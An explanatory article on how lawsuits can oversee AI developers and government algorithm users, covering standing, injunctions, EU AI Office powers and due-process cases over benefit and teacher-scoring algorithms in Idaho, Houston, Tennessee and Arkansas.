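# Courts as overseers of advanced AI developers and deployers

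## What court oversight of an AI developer involves

Court oversight of artificial intelligence is the use of lawsuits to check the organisations that build or use AI systems. The builders are mostly frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A deployer is an organisation, such as a hospital or welfare office, that uses an AI system on or for other people, whether or not it built the system. Judges in several countries have ruled on software that governments used to cut benefits, rate teachers or flag people for fraud, and they stopped some of it. Frontier developers came before the courts later, at first mostly over copyright. Four advocacy groups are now trying to halt the development of more capable models at five companies through Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations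 of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

### Courts and regulators

A court has no inspectors and cannot act on a dangerous model until someone sues. The judge then decides only that dispute. American federal courts apply these limits strictly. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously turned away doctors who objected to looser rules on an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used. The justices held that federal courts are not the place for general complaints about how government does its work.

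Court orders have limits too. An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* that federal judges may not issue injunctions broader than necessary to give the parties complete relief. Anyone who wants an order that protects people beyond the parties now has to justify it. But the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) found 16 cases in the following year in which judges issued new injunctions blocking a federal policy for everyone. Plaintiffs can also still bring a class action, which is one lawsuit on behalf of many people with the same complaint.

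A judge also has to be able to tell whether the defendant obeyed, because an order gets its force from the threat of punishment for disobedience. A judge can fairly easily check compliance with an order to stop using a formula until the defendant has explained it to the people whose care it sets, but not with an order to "make the model safe."

Regulators, unlike courts, can set rules before anyone is harmed, inspect without waiting for a complaint and, in some industries, refuse a licence. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug may go on sale, and on what conditions. The European Union's AI Office does not license models, but since 2 August 2026 it has had powers over the companies that provide them. According to the European Commission, it can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted,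 withdrawn or recalled. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The office did not need anyone to prove an injury before it sent its first formal requests for information. It sent them on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (GPAI is general-purpose AI).

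That comparison makes regulators look somewhat more effective than they are. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Advance rules can also arrive late. The EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

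### One lawsuit, from harm to order

An example can show the stages of a lawsuit. Suppose that Ruth, who has multiple sclerosis, receives forty hours of home nursing a week under a policy she bought from a private insurer. The insurer begins to use an AI system, built on a frontier developer's model, to decide how much care each customer needs. Ruth's hours fall to twenty-two, and she is hospitalized with an infection that a nurse would have caught. The rules below are those of the US federal courts, which Ruth can use because she lives in a different state from both companies and has more than $75,000 at stake. Otherwise she would sue in a state court.

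Ruth first needs standing, a sufficient stake in the dispute. She must show that she has suffered or will probably suffer an injury, that the defendant probably caused or will cause it, and that a ruling in her favour would probably put it right. Ruth can easily meet this test with her hospital bills and the letter cutting her hours. Her neighbour, who thinks that no computer should decide anyone's care, has no standing. The U.S. Supreme Court held in the abortion-drug case that a campaign group also lacks standing if its only loss is the money it spent on campaigning. The justices added that a plaintiff does not gain standing just because nobody else could sue. The dispute must also be ripe, meaning concrete enough to decide now. Ruth could not have sued a year earlier on the ground that the insurer might one day buy such software. Both requirements are hardest to meet for people worried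 about harm that is spread across the whole public or has not yet happened. State courts set their own standing rules, and some are more generous.

She also needs a cause of action, a legal ground for suing. She has an obvious one against the insurer, breach of contract. She has no contract with the frontier developer, so her lawyers try product liability, a maker's legal responsibility for harm caused by a defective product.

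The companies generally have 21 days to respond. Both file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case immediately because the law gives Ruth no claim even if everything she says is true. Suppose the judge allows the contract claim but dismisses the other. The frontier developer is then out of the case before it has had to hand over any documents and before anyone has decided whether its model was any good.

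The case against the insurer moves to discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents, data and testimony. Ruth's lawyers ask for the test results and for the emails in which managers discussed the cuts, and they question the insurer's engineers under oath. The insurer objects that some of this is a trade secret. The judge may issue a protective order limiting who may see the material. Even without such an order, the public has limited access to discovery. According to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, this questioning does not take place in open court, and what the parties exchange in discovery is not part of the trial record.

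All this is slow, and Ruth needs a nurse now. At the start of the case she can ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that prevents harm while the case goes on. She must usually show that she is likely to win and that waiting would do damage that money could not repair. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without notifying the insurer, though it lasts 14 days at most. The Congressional Research Service's *Lawsuits Against the Federal Government* notes that emergency litigation can go from first filing to a Supreme Court decision in months or even days, and that a temporary order can effectively settle the case.

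Without such an order, Ruth has to wait for trial. By the same account, the median federal civil case that reached trial in the year to June 2026 took 33.7 months to get there, and more than a quarter of pending civil cases were over three years old. At trial she has to show that her version is more likely true than not. Most plaintiffs never reach trial, because a judge resolves the case on the written filings or the parties settle, often on private terms. A settlement can also take the form of a consent decree, which the court adopts as its own order and can enforce.

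If Ruth wins, the judge can declare what her rights are, award her money, or issue a permanent injunction. Damages would cover her hospital bill but leave the system running. An injunction might require the insurer to restore her forty hours, but because she sued only for herself, the insurer could comply and keep cutting other customers' hours. She would probably have needed a class action to change the system for all the insurer's customers.

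The losing party can appeal. Three judges then check whether the trial court applied the law correctly, and they accept its findings of fact unless these are clearly wrong. The median appeal takes a little over ten months. A case that moved at the median pace through both trial and appeal would last about 44 months. The final appeal is to the Supreme Court, which hears 50 to 80 of the 7,000 to 8,000 cases it is asked to hear each year.

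### Three roles for courts

In Ruth's case, a court hears a claim against a private company. Plaintiffs in such cases rely on contract, negligence, product liability or consumer-protection statutes. One such statute is California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices.

If a state agency had cut her hours, the court would instead have conducted judicial review, which examines whether a public body had the power to do what it did, followed a fair procedure and respected people's rights. Judicial review does not apply directly to private companies, and it has its own rules of evidence. In some challenges to US federal agencies, for instance, judges work from the file that the agency compiled for its decision, and there is no discovery.

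Courts also review what governments do to AI companies. A developer fined by the EU can challenge the fine before the EU's judges, and an American company can sue to overturn a state safety law or a federal order that singles it out. In these cases, the court is checking the government that oversees the company. A win for the company may leave a risky product unsupervised, or it may stop a government from punishing a business it disliked.

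### Who sues, and what follows from it

Solow-Niederman (2024) argues in *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* that private claims like Ruth's already govern the AI industry, though they may look too small and scattered to do so. When a judge resolves a dispute over an AI system, the ruling guides later judges, and other companies adjust their behaviour before anyone sues them. This holds even for copyright, which rests on a statute. AI companies' main defence is fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, and Congress deliberately left judges to work out its limits case by case.

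If lawsuits are a form of regulation, the people who sue determine which issues get regulated. Solow-Niederman examined fourteen private suits over generative AI filed in American courts by 1 October 2023. Most were about copyright. Many of the plaintiffs were established authors, artists or large companies, which had money at stake and a statute suited to their complaint. Except for suits in New York, Delaware and Georgia, all were in one federal district in northern California, where many of the technology companies have their headquarters. People with vaguer injuries did worse. In *Doe v. GitHub*, a suit over an AI coding tool, the judge dismissed the privacy claims in 2023 because the plaintiffs had not identified which of their private information was involved.

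The particular facts of early cases can also influence the rules for AI developers. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the photo agency's complaint showed a generated picture of two footballers with a bent leg and merged arms. Solow-Niederman worries that a judge might react to the ugliness of the image, which has little to do with infringement, and then announce a rule for every image generator. *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* concerned a legal search engine that predates ChatGPT, but its outcome could shape what chatbot makers believe they may copy. Similarly, courts still follow a single appeals court's early reading of Section 230, the US statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

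She also sees benefits in lawsuits, which tie abstract worries to particular facts and can force the disclosure of information that legislators then use. In her own example, though, OpenAI avoided disclosure. It tried to move a libel suit, *Walters v. OpenAI*, from state to federal court, and the federal judge ordered it to name the members of its corporate entities. OpenAI gave up the move rather than name them, and the case went back to state court.

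Her remedy is more litigation, by more kinds of plaintiff in more places. She wants the first rulings to be narrow so that they don't constrain later judges, and regulators to cover what courts do badly. The argument is persuasive within limits. Fourteen early suits are a small sample, and the argument depends on a broad sense of "regulation" that includes anything that constrains behaviour, intended or not. A copyright ruling can greatly constrain a frontier developer, and cost it a great deal of money, without addressing whether its next model is dangerous.

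### Four tests of effectiveness

Whether court oversight is effective therefore depends on more than whether plaintiffs win. Four tests matter, and each corresponds to a point at which Ruth's case could have failed:

1. Does a legal ground reach the defendant? The frontier developer left her case because hers did not.
2. Can the court see what the system does? This depends on discovery, on experts who can interpret what it produces, and on whether anybody, including the developer, can explain the system's output.
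3. Does the court's order change conduct? A company can pay damages and carry on, or replace one faulty system with another.
4. Does the order come in time? A ruling after 44 months may concern a model that its maker retired long before.

Failing one of these can make the other three irrelevant. For example, a court with full access to a system achieves little if its order comes after the harm.

Lawsuits over government algorithms provide the fullest record for applying these tests. Lawyers have been bringing them for years, and several have ended in a redesign. The AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), based on a workshop with lawyers who had brought such cases, describes an Arkansas system that allotted home care to Medicaid patients and misjudged the needs of people with cerebral palsy or diabetes. The errors were found only during the lawsuit, through a careful examination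 of the code and its documentation. Such challenges are also extremely expensive to bring, according to the report.

Frontier models differ from these systems in ways that mostly make a court's work harder. The Arkansas software had one fixed purpose, so an expert could compare its answers with what patients needed. A general-purpose model does thousands of things, and its developer may not know in advance what customers will use it for. A patient whose care hours are cut knows that she has lost something and roughly who is responsible, but the victims of a frontier model may be hard to identify or, if the concern is a future catastrophe, may not exist yet. The defendant in Arkansas was also a public body, as was the Houston school district that scored teachers with secret software. Those teachers could invoke the US Constitution against the district, but a frontier developer's customers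 have no such claim against the company.

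## Due process: the right to notice, reasons and a hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states to take away a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment puts the same limit on the federal government. Courts read this partly as a rule about procedure. A government body that takes any of these from someone must tell them what it is doing and why, and give them a fair chance to answer. Americans who sue over government algorithms have won on procedural due process more often than on any other ground. It suits such cases because plaintiffs can win by showing that they had no way to find out whether the algorithm got their case wrong, without having to prove that it did.

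"Property" here includes a benefit that the law entitles someone to receive and a job that a public employer can end only for good cause.

### The balancing test

How much procedure a person is owed depends on the case. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's federal disability benefits after reviewing his medical file, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare payments. Eldridge lost. The justices thought that a hearing afterwards was enough, since disability decisions rested mostly on doctors' reports and the benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need. They weighed three factors:

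1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of more safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Suppose Ruth's home nursing comes from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which the states run with federal money. A state formula cuts her yearly care budget from $60,000 to $40,000, and the letter gives only the new figure. She has a protected interest because the rules entitle her to the benefit she already receives. The first factor weighs heavily in her favour, since without enough care she may end up in hospital or a nursing home.

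For the second factor, a judge has to ask where the formula could go wrong and which safeguard would catch the error. The assessor may have ticked the wrong box, which Ruth could see from a copy of the completed assessment. The formula may give too little weight to multiple sclerosis, which she could discover only from the weights or from tests of the formula on other patients. If it ignores an unusual need of hers, she needs a human reviewer with the power to raise her budget. Under the third factor, posting a copy of the assessment costs the state almost nothing, but bringing a programmer to every hearing would be expensive. A judge would probably order the copy, the reasons and a proper appeal, but hesitate to require the programmer to attend.

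A hypothetical example illustrates the test's logic, though judges do not use numbers when they apply it. Suppose 4,000 people are in the programme and 400 of them have annual budgets that are $8,000 too low. If a clear explanation would let half of those 400 get the mistake corrected, explanations would be worth $1.6 million a year to those 200 people. Sending all 4,000 people a letter at $50 each would cost the state $200,000.

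A judge who applies the same reasoning to one person at a time can undervalue an expensive safeguard. Paying an expert $30,000 to examine the code looks wasteful when one patient has $8,000 at stake, but cheap if the expert finds a fault that affects all 400 patients. The law professor Danielle Keats Citron made this point in *Technological Due Process* (2008), which largely started the academic debate over automated decisions and due process.

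Citron argued that the law had developed around an official who applies a known rule to one person and can explain the result. Automation disrupts that arrangement because programmers can change a policy by mistake when they translate it into code, without the public notice that a new rule normally requires. In Colorado's benefits system, her main example, programmers had written in more than 900 incorrect rules. Hearing officers also tend to trust a computer's answer. Citron wanted agencies to test their software, publish the code, and record the facts and rules behind each decision. She wanted hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on the computer, and she thought that agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion. American courts have not adopted her whole programme, but judges have reached parts of it by applying the *Mathews* factors.

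### Idaho's care budgets

*K.W. v. Armstrong*, filed in 2012, is the closest real case to Ruth's. The plaintiffs were adults in Idaho with developmental disabilities who qualified for a place in an institution but lived at home or in the community with Medicaid-funded help. The state set an annual budget for each of them, and in July 2011 it wrote to tell them it had lowered their budgets.

Judge B. Lynn Winmill described how the budgets were calculated in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). An assessor visited the participant, filled in a form of about six pages on needs such as feeding and mobility, and typed the answers into a program called the budget tool. The tool started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each answer. The budget for one plaintiff, K.C., started at $24,476.75, fell by $3,190.68 for her age, rose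 by $8,881.87 for her living situation, and changed again with other answers. Participants then had to plan their care within the total.

The letters did not explain why a budget had fallen. Stanley (2017) reports in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* that Idaho refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret. The families' lawyer, Ritchie Eppink, told the US Senate that they saw the formula only because they sued (*Testimony of Ritchie Eppink*, 2023).

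Winmill stopped the cuts early in the case and returned the plaintiffs' budgets to their earlier level until the state could write an adequate letter. He later extended the order to all of the roughly 3,600 people in the programme, which restored more than $16 million in assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*. The state appealed, arguing that a lower budget did not deprive anyone of property. The appeals court disagreed and upheld the wider order, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015).

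The state drafted three versions of its letter, and Winmill rejected them all. His objection to the last one shows how specific an explanation has to be. The third version included a box for the assessor to tick if she had "observed or verified" a change in the participant's abilities. An assessor could tick it because a relative said the participant now dressed himself, and write nothing more. The participant would then not know what to dispute. Winmill suggested a separate box for changes the assessor had verified, with space to explain how she had verified them.

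Access to the tool also let the plaintiffs examine how the state had built it. The state had started with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and had to discard about 1,300 as plainly erroneous. Another 643 had a Medicaid number that matched nothing in its systems, and others were incomplete or impossible, including one that gave one person a budget of $24 million. That left 733 usable records, about a fifth of the original number, and they substantially underrepresented one region. The state argued that 733 was still a large enough sample. Winmill answered that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to a lack of quality control.

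State staff estimated that the tool gave between 10% and 15% of participants too little. The state showed that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, but Winmill thought that hundreds of people could still be left without enough care. The state had once let staff reconsider the tool's figures, and 62% of budgets went up when they did, but it had abolished that step. It also knew that it needed to recalculate the tool annually but had never done so. A manager testified that the state had meant to test the tool regularly but had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

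Because the tool was so unreliable, the appeal mattered a great deal. A manager could raise a budget only for "health and safety," which no regulation defined, and she gave no reasons when she refused. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. When the plaintiffs' lawyer asked a manager how the state ensured that people with nobody to help them could appeal, she replied, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

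Winmill applied the *Mathews* factors to these facts. Nobody disputed that the private interest was substantial. The lack of a clear standard created a high risk of error, and writing one would place some burden on the state but would also make its hearings quicker and more accurate. He reasoned in the same way about the booklet that assessors used to score a person's abilities. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state would not let participants use the booklet at hearings because the publisher feared losing sales and the test's confidentiality. Winmill held that the risk of a wrongful cut outweighed the publisher's concerns, which a protective order could mostly address.

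Winmill gave the state 90 days to produce four plans: to let participants use the booklet in appeals, to find each of them a competent helper, to define "health and safety," and to improve the tool and test it regularly. He also held that the tool's unreliability in itself violated due process. But he rejected the plaintiffs' argument that the budget limits discriminated against them on their face, and he refused to rule that any cut would automatically put them at serious risk of ending up in an institution.

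The parties then settled. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) opened the state's budget-setting methods to inspection and copying. According to the court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025), Winmill approved a wider agreement in January 2017 in which the state promised a new, constitutionally adequate tool, and the court kept the power to enforce that agreement.

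Replacing the formula has taken much longer than making it public. The state considered another assessment tool, whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from reading the manual, and asked the court to allow the ban. In 2023 a magistrate judge refused, writing that it "defies logic," as the ACLU of Idaho reported. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outsider who helps the two sides reach decisions and reports to the judge. The search for a fair assessment tool was still going on in September 2025, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025). More than thirteen years after the case began, the state had yet to put a fair system in place, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

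### Houston's teacher scores

Idaho had built its own formula, but Houston's public school district rented one from SAS, a software company, and never saw how it worked. Education Week (2017) reported that nine teachers and their union sued in 2014. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas ruled on their claims in the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

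The software measured how much a teacher's pupils had improved on standardized tests compared with the state average. SAS divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and sorted teachers into five categories, with those scoring below −2 in the lowest. The teachers' expert pointed out that scores of −2.01 and −1.99 do not differ meaningfully, yet they put teachers in different categories. In some years pupils' results made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly by whether they met that goal.

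The district said it had not dismissed anyone solely for a low score. Smith found evidence that it had tried to, and a realistic threat to the teachers' jobs was enough anyway because they wanted an injunction rather than money. Teachers on continuing contracts had a protected interest in keeping their jobs because the district could dismiss them only for good cause, and teachers on fixed terms had such an interest until the term ended.

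A Texas teacher facing dismissal already had a right to a lawyer or other representative, a hearing and the chance to cross-examine witnesses. Smith found that these rights were of little use against a score that nobody could check. SAS treated its software as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The district conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own score. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores either, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher had. Even a known error would stay in place for the time being, since the district told teachers that correcting one score meant paying SAS to rerun the whole analysis, which might change everyone else's. A teacher therefore could not verify her own score without the data behind all the others.

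Smith relied on *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after urine tests showed traces of cocaine. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed and the controllers could not have them retested. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and could question its director, but the court ruled that this was not enough. Smith thought the teachers had an even stronger case, because experts agree on how to detect cocaine but not on how to measure good teaching.

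The district replied that the score was only one factor that a hearing officer might consider. A similar argument had helped to justify the use of a secret risk score in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin sentencing case, but Smith did not believe that a Houston hearing officer would feel free to ignore the number by which the district defined an ineffective teacher. He also did not want to force SAS to reveal its software. He wrote that if an agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the right remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secret intact.

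The teachers' other three claims failed. The first was that using the scores was irrational because they were volatile, biased against teachers of certain kinds of class, and inconsistent with other measures of good teaching. But a government policy survives this kind of challenge if its connection to a legitimate goal is even debatable, and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. A court in Tennessee had already accepted a similar system that worked at a 68% confidence level. Smith assumed the teachers' criticisms were correct and still ruled against them, because the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools." He also held that the system was not too vague, since teachers knew they could lose their jobs over a low score. He found no unequal treatment in an alleged policy of making supervisors align their classroom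 ratings with the scores.

On this reading, procedural due process gave the teachers a right to check that SAS had followed its own method and used the right pupils' results, but no right to a method that measures good teaching. A district could therefore lawfully dismiss teachers on the basis of a poor formula if it published the formula, let them rerun it and gave them a hearing.

That is hard to reconcile with Winmill's view that the unreliability of Idaho's tool was a violation in itself. The facts may explain some of the difference. Idaho's own staff believed that the tool shortchanged hundreds of disabled people, and the state had stopped testing it and no longer let staff routinely correct its figures. But each ruling came from a trial court, whose decisions do not bind other judges, and the Idaho parties settled after Winmill's ruling. For a plaintiff elsewhere, arguing that she cannot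 check a system would be safer than arguing that it is unreliable.

Smith's ruling denied the district a victory without trial on the procedural claim, but it did not decide the case for the teachers. The two sides settled later that year. According to the AFT, the national teachers' union, the district agreed to restrict its use of such scores, create a panel to advise on teacher appraisal, and pay $237,000 in legal costs. The union said this ended dismissals over the scores in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard (statement reproduced in Ravitch, 2017, *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston*). The court was not responsible for all of that change, since the district had ended its contract with SAS in 2016, before Smith ruled, though it was still considering such models, including SAS's.

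### Tennessee's eligibility system

In *A.M.C. v. Smith*, people had lost their health insurance. Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people, and in March 2019 it began using new software to decide who remained eligible. Deloitte and other contractors built the system for more than $400 million, according to Gizmodo's *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands of People's Medicaid*. The system often failed to load the right data and assigned people to the wrong households.

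Thirty-five children and adults brought a class action in 2020. In August 2022, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee allowed most of it to proceed as a class action but refused a preliminary injunction (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2022). After a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled on 26 August 2024 that the state had violated the Constitution, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. He wrote that people should not need "luck, perseverance, or zealous lawyering" to get healthcare benefits the law already gives them (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2024).

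Medicaid has dozens of eligibility categories, so a woman who no longer qualifies as the parent of a young child may still qualify because of a disability. Crenshaw found that programming errors and design defects kept the software from consistently checking every category, even when TennCare had the necessary information. TennCare nevertheless told people in its letters that it had considered all the categories, rules and facts, so anyone who believed the letters had little reason to appeal.

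The letters cited a 95-page compendium of regulations to support the decision. They did not mention that a person with a good reason for missing a deadline could ask for an exception, or that TennCare would reconsider a case if the missing papers arrived within 90 days. People who appealed could still be denied a hearing, because TennCare required them to first show a "valid factual dispute." It also turned down people who said they had missed a deadline because its letter never reached them. Crenshaw held that all of this violated due process.

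Every due process violation in his summary of the case concerns these letters, exceptions and hearings. He found that the faulty programming breached the Americans with Disabilities Act, because the categories that the software missed included some for disabled people. An error that does not violate due process can therefore still be unlawful if an ordinary statute covers it. The plaintiffs lost outright on five of the fifteen questions that the court had agreed to decide for the whole class. They failed to prove, for example, that TennCare had no system for accommodating disabled people, or that it had broken a duty to hold hearings within 90 days.

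Crenshaw sent the parties to mediation, with a hearing on remedies to follow if it failed, according to the Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*. He had put off deciding whether the state could afford to obey an injunction. In September 2024, the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee's *Agreed Order Granting Motion to Alter or Amend the Judgment* (2024) confirmed that his ruling was not final and that the time for an appeal would start only with a final judgment after the mediation or any later proceedings. In the Tennessee Justice Center's *Litigation*, the plaintiffs' lawyers still described the case as ongoing in March 2026, with appeals possible.

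### Whom the right binds

None of this would help Ruth against a private insurer. Due process binds only the government and, in some circumstances, private parties that act for it. Lawyers call this limit the state action requirement. Public funding alone does not satisfy it. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), Medicaid patients complained that private nursing homes had decided to move them to lower levels of care without proper notice or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the state was not responsible for these decisions, even though it paid the bills, because they were medical judgments made by private parties.

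State permission alone does not make a private company a state actor. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance v. Sullivan* (1999), Pennsylvania law allowed private insurers to withhold payment for an injured worker's treatment while a reviewer decided whether the treatment was necessary. The US Supreme Court held that the insurers were not acting for the state when they withheld payment. A company is more likely to count as a state actor if the government compels its decision, or if it performs a function that traditionally only governments have performed.

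An agency keeps its due process duties when it buys software. The Houston teachers sued their district, not SAS, over scores that SAS would not explain to the district. In Tennessee, the sole defendant was the official who ran TennCare, not Deloitte. If a state used a frontier developer's model to set care hours, the state would likewise have to give reasons that a patient could contest, or it would have to stop using the model for that purpose. The developer would owe the patient nothing under the Constitution, though it might lose a customer.

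Houston's software gave teachers only a number, so the lack of an explanation was obvious. A language model might make the state's task harder because it can write a fluent justification for each decision. The state would need some way to show that the justification matched how the model had reached its answer. Otherwise, the state's letters could mislead people as TennCare's did.

The plaintiff must also have lost, or be about to lose, something that counts as liberty or property. Smith noted that a federal court in Tennessee had found no protected interest in a teacher's performance bonus. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a university teacher on a one-year contract had no protected interest in a second year. A job applicant rejected by a city's hiring software would usually fail for a similar reason, because she never had the job. Someone who fears that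 a frontier developer's next model will be dangerous has an even weaker due process claim, since the company is private and no official has decided anything about her.

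## Lack of legal authority and disproportionate intrusion on rights

A public body's use of software can be unlawful even if the body explains every decision and gives everyone a fair hearing. The body may never have had the legal power to use it, as Australia's government conceded in 2019 about Robodebt, a scheme that calculated welfare debts from averaged income. Or it may have had the power but skipped the legally required procedure for making rules. In Europe, a court can also reject a system because it intrudes on a right, usually privacy, more than its purpose justifies. A plaintiff who relies on these grounds doesn't have to show a loss of liberty or property, which the American due process cases required.

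### Arkansas's unannounced algorithm

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled people on low incomes with bathing, eating and other daily tasks at home. For about seventeen years, state nurses assessed each person and used their own judgment to set the weekly hours of care, up to 56. The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) describes how the state replaced that judgment in January 2016 with an algorithm, the Resource Utilization Groups system (RUGs). Nurses still filled in a form with 286 questions, but software used the answers to place each person in one of 23 tiers. The state gave each tier a fixed number of weekly hours, from 6 to 81. Nurses could not move someone they thought was in the wrong tier.

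*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that the state expected the software to cost less than nurses and avoid favouritism. By May 2016 the software had cut the hours of 47% of the people in the programme and raised those of 43%. Those who later sued in state court were among the most disabled and said they had lost an average of 43% of their hours. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy and needs help with everything he does, went from 56 hours to 32, and Louella Jones went from 40 to 19. Jones testified that she had sat in soiled clothes and gone without food because she could not prepare her own meals.

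Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, a woman of about 90 with Alzheimer's disease, sued first in federal court. In July 2016, Judge D.P. Marshall Jr. declined to stop the state from using its assessment questionnaire (US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016)), and the case went to trial that October. Brant Fries, who had written the algorithm, testified. In cross-examination, the plaintiffs' lawyer, Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, asked him to work out Jacobs's tier by hand from her assessment. His answer did not match the computer's, and the state's lawyer had to tell the court there had been a mistake. Fries accepted that there were probably others, but Calo and Citron report that he offered no systematic way to find them.

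The algorithm ran to 17 pages of code, which a contractor had to translate into its own software. The contractor had installed a version that left out diabetes, and it had separately miscoded cerebral palsy, which reduced the hours of most of the people affected. Fries did not consider the missing diabetes items an error, and New York used the same version, but nobody at the state agency had noticed either the omission or the miscoding. De Liban found more problems by comparing the code and the assessment handbook with the records of over 150 people who had asked him for help. For example, one person was recorded as having no "foot problems" because the foot was missing.

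Despite these discoveries, Jacobs won only part of her case. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), decided in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, Marshall ruled that the state had violated due process by not giving her adequate notice of the reasons for the cut. He rejected her claim that the state lacked ascertainable standards for setting hours. Calo and Citron write that he stopped the state from automating home-care decisions until it could explain them, but his judgment describes an injunction granting Jacobs relief on her notice claims. She died eleven days after he ruled. According to Davis's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*, the court later awarded Legal Aid $83,787 in fees and costs, about half its request.

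In January 2017, Ledgerwood and six others brought a claim in state court on a different ground. Arkansas law requires an agency to give at least 30 days' notice before it changes a rule, describe what it intends to do, and let interested people comment. A rule is invalid unless the agency substantially follows these steps. In its 2015 notice, the state announced only that two care programmes would merge under a new name and that the rate for personal care would rise from $4.19 to $4.50 per 15 minutes. The notice did not mention RUGs. The state also wrote to people in the programme that they would "continue to receive the same services." The algorithm appeared in the proposed rule and its policy manual, part of a 242-page packet, and the state argued that this was enough notice.

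Judge Wendell Griffen disagreed and issued a temporary restraining order, which the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld in November 2017. The state had already cut the plaintiffs' hours once, and the justices also rejected an argument that the dispute was not ripe because any future cuts were speculative.

That order protected only the seven plaintiffs. On 14 May 2018, Griffen barred the state from using the algorithm on anyone until it had made the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. This order reached many more people than the federal one because it rested on a different legal ground. Jacobs had won because the notice to her was defective, whereas Griffen found the defect in the rule itself, and a rule that the state never validly made cannot set anybody's hours. The seven plaintiffs therefore stopped the algorithm's use across the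 state without a class action.

The state quickly tried to bring the algorithm back through an emergency rule, which would have let it skip the usual notice and comment. Griffen blocked the rule as "deliberate and calculated disobedience" of his order and held the department in contempt the week after his original ruling, according to Davis's *DHS found in contempt over rule changes*. The state's supreme court later overturned the contempt finding, five to two. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, the majority thought the department had complied with Griffen's order by adopting the emergency rule.

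The plaintiffs could not get the old system back either. Legal Aid argued that nurses could set the hours again in the meantime, but an official at the federal agency that oversees Medicaid replied that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion," according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The state then made a new rule with proper notice, and Griffen lifted his injunction. In April 2019, the Arkansas Supreme Court dismissed the state's appeal in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* because there was nothing left to decide. The state courts had never had to rule on whether the algorithm measured people's needs correctly.

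From 2019 Arkansas used a different, less complex algorithmic system. It classed 30% of the people in the programme as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who had fought the earlier system. Many lost their care before they could appeal, although the advocates say they had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal.

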